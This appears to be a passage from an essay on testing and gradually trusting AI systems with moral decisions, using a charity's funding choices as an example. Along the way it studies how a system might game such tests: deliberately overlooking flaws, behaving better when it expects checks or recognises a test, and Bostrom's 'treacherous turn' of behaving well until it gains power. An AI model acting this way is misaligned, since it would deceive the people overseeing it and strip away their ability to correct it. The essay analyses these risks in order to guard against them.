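| For its own view, no planted flaw | +3.1 | +3.4 |
| For its own view, planted flaw | −1.9 | +2.9 |
| Against its own view, no planted flaw | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Against its own view, planted flaw | −2.2 | −3.6 |

System A takes off about 5 points for a flaw, whether the argument is for or against its view. System B takes off 2.6 points for a flaw in an argument against its view but only 0.5 in an argument for it. System B is much less critical of arguments it agrees with, as people often are.

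Examiners can make this test too hard to pass themselves. With a computer's help, they can insert a double count at a random place in a 10,000-step argument and record its location, even though a human reader might need months to find it. The harder test still measures only one ability, and a system could find every double count yet have a poor grasp of what people owe each other. A superior system might also see that a flaw is harmless because the conclusion follows without that step. Examiners should therefore plant flaws in steps that the conclusion depends on, and ask the system about any pair it rates equally.

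Lind might fairly object that planting flaws in the arguments brings back an external standard, since he designed his test to score people by their own principles. But this standard requires only that arguments get their facts and logic right, and a system can hardly reject that while claiming to reason well.

The change would also remove most of Lind's evidence that the test works. Three of the four predictions he checks it against concern Kohlberg's types: people prefer the types in the expected order, their ratings of neighbouring types are the most strongly correlated, and people with higher scores prefer the higher types more clearly. The fourth is that nobody can fake a higher score. A system couldn't pretend to find a well-hidden flaw, but it could overlook flaws on purpose, or be harder on its own side during the test than it usually is.

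The new test would need new predictions that could fail. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger". This is unusually easy with AI systems because researchers can retrain them. They could train a copy of a model to favour vaccination programmes whatever the evidence, then give the test to both the original and the biased copy. If the biased copy did just as well on the charity dilemma, the test would not be measuring fairness to arguments.

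A good measure of fairness to arguments might not measure fairness to people. In three studies, Faiciuc (2023) compared Lind's existing test with a questionnaire on social and moral reflection. The results suggest that the questionnaire may better reflect impartial benevolence, which is concern for people's welfare regardless of who they are.

For the last step, examiners could let the system work as the charity's adviser for several months, with access to its emails, budgets and field reports, the kind of unfiltered material that Snoswell and colleagues recommend. The examiners could hide similarly flawed arguments in this material. Suppose the system marked down 95% of the flawed arguments for its own view in the test, but relied on 40 of the 100 such arguments it met at work. Its test score would then be a poor guide to its conduct. Even matching results would mean little if the system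 had recognised the job as another test.

### From an answer to a permission

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, argues that examiners should validate a proposed use of a score rather than the test itself. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can drive a bus. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains that the purpose of any assessment is a defensible decision about the test-taker. Kane divides the argument for that decision into four inferences, which the following example applies to a charity whose trustees want to let the system allocate its money.

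| Inference | What the trustees must believe | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A lower rating for the flawed version shows that the system noticed the flaw | The system reacts to clumsy wording left by the edit |
| Generalisation | It would score about the same on other pairs of this kind | One team wrote all the pairs, and the system has learned its habits |
| Extrapolation | It reasons as well in its real work as in the test | It is more careful when it expects someone to check, or the work needs abilities that the test leaves out |
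| Implications | The trustees should therefore let it allocate the money | A mistake would cost too much, or nobody could correct it |

Each inference depends on the ones before it. If the trustees are 95% confident in the first and, given the earlier ones, 90%, 50% and 70% confident in the next three, they should be only about 30% confident in the whole argument. A much longer test might raise the 90% to 100%, which would bring their overall confidence to 33%. Raising the 50% to 60% instead would bring it to 36%.

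Extrapolation from the test to real work is the weakest inference here. The examiners can partly test it by watching the system at work, but that work includes deciding how much a person's sight is worth compared with a child's life. They can't plant a flaw to test whether the system gives blindness too little weight, because nobody can prove what the right weight is. If the trustees only wanted the system to find mistakes in funding proposals, their argument wouldn't depend on that judgment. The same score could therefore justify letting the system check proposals without justifying letting it make funding decisions.

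Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", in which a test result encourages trust that it doesn't support. They argue that publicity about language models passing the bar exam has had this effect. A US judge in Wyoming has since sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. The exam results may not have contributed to the lawyers' mistake, but they were weak evidence that a model could find real precedents, which is a different task from answering exam questions well.

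### What should count as passing?

The trustees also need a standard for the system's own verdicts. Most existing evaluations use agreement with human verdicts, so a system loses marks wherever it is right and people are wrong. Even a system with no better moral insight than people may be unable to match their verdicts without contradicting itself because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a group's combined judgments can be inconsistent. In the example below, a panel of three considers a medical trial, and each member's views are consistent.

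| | The trial deceives patients | Deceiving patients is always wrong | The trial is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A system that agreed with the majority on all three questions would hold both that the trial does something that is always wrong and that the trial isn't wrong.

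Snoswell and colleagues would ask instead whether a system is reasonable, an idea they take from Rawls. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, has adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. Giving a promise slightly too much weight might be a reasonable mistake, but advising someone to poison a rival would not be. The aim is to let people cooperate with such a system even when they disagree with it, because they can predict what it will do and take precautions against its mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey checked whether verdicts were reasonable.

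The requirements about reasons and consistency apply better to a superior system than those about verdicts and mistakes. Such a system might reach verdicts that nearly everyone considers unacceptable, as an abolitionist in a slave-owning society might have done. It might also make mistakes that no person would make, and people could neither predict these nor tell them apart from insights. The standard is therefore better for deciding whether people can live with a system than for finding out whether it reasons better than they do.

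The position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, August 2026) criticises the field for testing the wrong thing. It distinguishes a problem about values from a problem about norms. A system solves the first if it can match how a given population would answer a moral question. It solves the second if it can start from a moral theory, apply the theory's principles to the relevant features of a case, and validly derive a verdict. These skills are separate, so a system that gives weight to harm has not yet shown that it can tell when a utilitarian would add up everyone's harms, or when a Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means, regardless of the total harm.

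Kierans and colleagues compare nine existing benchmarks and find none that meets all their requirements. One of them, MoReBench, corrects its scores for length so that systems can't gain marks by rambling, but a system can then gain marks by leaving out most of its reasoning. Kierans and colleagues want experts in several ethical traditions to record each theory's principles and how they apply. Examiners would mark the reasoning separately from the verdict. They would also test systems with and without help, to find out whether a system that failed to apply a principle couldn't do so or only needed prompting.

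This standard doesn't require anyone to know which moral theory is true. An expert who rejects Kant can still see that an argument isn't Kantian if it defends deceiving one patient by adding up the benefits to others, and examiners could plant that flaw in a test. But experts often disagree about what a theory implies, and a system could derive Kantian verdicts perfectly without being disposed to act on any of them. If its ethics went beyond every theory we have, the experts would have no data to compare it with.

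### Who sets the standard where cultures differ?

Kierans and colleagues suggest experts in consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. An examiner could easily recruit all of them from philosophy departments in Europe and North America. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks in existing evaluations come from Western philosophy and psychology, with rare exceptions such as a set of tests based on ancient Sanskrit tales.

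Their own answer is that the users or community a system serves should be able to steer its moral outlook, within commonsense bounds. Doctors in one country may tell a patient first that she has cancer, while those in another tell her family first, and a steerable system could follow either custom. But a community might also want the system to refuse treatment to a religious minority. Commonsense bounds should prevent this, but somebody has to set them, and the majority's common sense may itself be at fault.

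Examiners in different countries could use the same planted flaws, because an error such as counting the same child twice is a mistake everywhere. Each community could set its own range of acceptable verdicts for decisions that affect only its members, as long as those who stand to lose have a real say.

Decisions that affect several communities need a compromise. Bentham's Bulldog suggests one for the case where there are no moral facts to discover. An AI system would act as if moral theories held seats in a parliament, in proportion to how many people would accept each theory after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats. Nobody can survey people after ideal reflection, so somebody would have to estimate the result. If the system made the estimate itself, it would be deciding how many seats each theory gets in the parliament that guides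 its own actions.

### How much trust should a pass earn?

Doctors already adjust what they require of a decision-maker to the stakes. In the 1980s, the bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale for judging whether patients can decide for themselves. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment for a serious illness need only be aware of the situation and agree. A patient facing a less clear-cut choice must understand the options. A patient who refuses a life-saving treatment must appreciate the consequences and give reasons that make sense given their own beliefs. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view.

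Mark Wicclair and other critics objected that a patient could then be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, even though both choices require understanding the same facts. They also feared that doctors would use the stricter standard to overrule refusals they disliked. One reply is that the necessary abilities stay the same, and only the evidence for them must be stronger when more is at stake.

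This objection has much less force for AI systems. Competent patients have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and a demand for further proof can violate it. A charity's AI system has no comparable right to spend the charity's money. (Bentham's Bulldog expects that AI systems with minds of their own may deserve political rights, which would revive the objection.)

A risk-related standard can become very demanding. Suppose that letting the system decide saves the charity £10 per decision, and a bad decision costs £1,000. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the system makes fewer than 1 extra bad decision in 100. About 300 decisions in a row without a bad one would give the trustees 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If a bad decision cost £1 million, the limit would be 1 in 100,000, and they would need about 300,000 good decisions in a row. Both calculations assume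 that the trustees can recognise a bad decision. For a choice that people can make only once, such as whether to give up control permanently, there can be no such record.

Small decisions can add up too. If 10,000 charities use the same system, a slight bias against disabled people could do more harm than one large mistake, even though no single decision would seem important enough to need a strict test.

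Medical training offers a way to extend trust gradually. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors entrust trainees with one professional activity at a time, such as admitting a patient with pneumonia. A trainee may be ready to do one activity alone but still need close supervision in another. The usual scale has five levels, and the right-hand column below lists suggested equivalents for the charity's system.

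| Level | Medical trainee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Records its verdicts, which the trustees read only after deciding |
| 2 | Acts with the supervisor in the room | Recommends, and a trustee decides every case |
| 3 | Acts with the supervisor close by | Decides, but a trustee can stop the payment |
| 4 | Acts alone | Decides, and auditors check a sample later |
| 5 | Supervises other trainees | Assesses other AI systems |

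Tara Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2008 that, besides knowledge and skill, supervisors consider whether trainees know their limits, are conscientious and tell the truth, because a supervisor who has left the room has to rely on the trainee's account of what happened. The rebuilt test mostly measures skill, but the months of work at the charity would give the trustees some evidence about the other qualities.

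The comparison with trainees fails in two ways. First, a senior surgeon can do the operation and see when a trainee is doing it badly, but the supervisors of a superior system would gradually lose that ability as the system took on harder moral questions. Second, and more dangerously, a capable AI system might behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour was the best way to gain power, and stop once nobody could prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in 2014 and called it a "treacherous turn". A human trainee could in principle do the same, but would rarely gain much from years of pretence and could harm only a limited number of patients.

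A flawless trial is good evidence against carelessness, but not against the possibility that the system is behaving well only until it has more power. Suppose the trustees begin with a 90% chance that the system is competent and well-intentioned, an 8% chance that it is well-intentioned but careless, and a 2% chance that it is competent and waiting for more power. A careless system would almost certainly make a visible mistake during a long trial. If the trial goes perfectly, the chance that the system is competent and well-intentioned rises to about 98%, but the chance that it is waiting also rises slightly, to about 2.2%.

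The trustees could look for evidence that is harder for a patient deceiver to control, such as what researchers can detect inside the system. They could also make every promotion reversible and never give the system the power to block its own demotion. These precautions limit the damage from misplaced trust, but they work only while people can still tell that something has gone wrong.

### Should people hand over moral decisions at all?

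Some critics think that no test result could justify handing over moral decisions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, even ones computers could do. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that we should aim to understand why an action is right, and that someone who takes another's word for it lacks this understanding. Neither objection depends on the system making mistakes, so a perfect score would not refute either.

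Hills's argument is strongest for personal decisions, such as how to treat a friend, and weaker for institutional ones. A patient who needs a kidney has more reason to care whether the rule is fair than whether each committee member has grown morally by thinking about it. Weizenbaum's argument is harder to limit to personal decisions, but it is an argument against letting computers decide, so people could accept it and still use a system to find flaws in their own reasoning.

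Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge also has moral downsides. Most sentient creatures are wild animals, for example, and most people have never considered whether their suffering matters. AI advice might not be enough to correct such errors. People correct the moral mistakes that are easiest for them to give up, so they tend to resist correcting the ones that remain. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks a human veto would make decisions worse, and compares it to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

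The argument about advice is good, but the chess comparison is weaker, because everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win. A veto protects people from a system with bad aims as well as from one that makes mistakes. If we keep the trustees' original 2% chance that the system is waiting for power, a veto would be worth keeping if the harm it could prevent in that case were more than 49 times the loss it would cause in the other 98%. A ratio that high is quite plausible for a decision about who governs, but much less so for one about cataract operations.

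Bentham's Bulldog would require more than a good test score before handing power to AI systems. The conditions include strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and success at less important work such as running a company. Philosophers could help judge how well the systems do philosophy. Governments might also require leading systems from different companies to agree on a plan. An early handover should include a legal way for humans to take back control. Someone could accept all this and still think that no existing method can provide strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming.

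People who refuse to defer to the system could at least measure part of the harm their refusal does. A hospital committee could keep its own kidney rule and have the system record, at level 1, whom it would have chosen. After ten years, researchers could use survival data to estimate how many more patients the system's choices would have saved. If the estimate was 200, the committee would owe those patients' families an explanation. It might have a good one, for example if the system would have saved those lives only by passing over everyone above a certain age.
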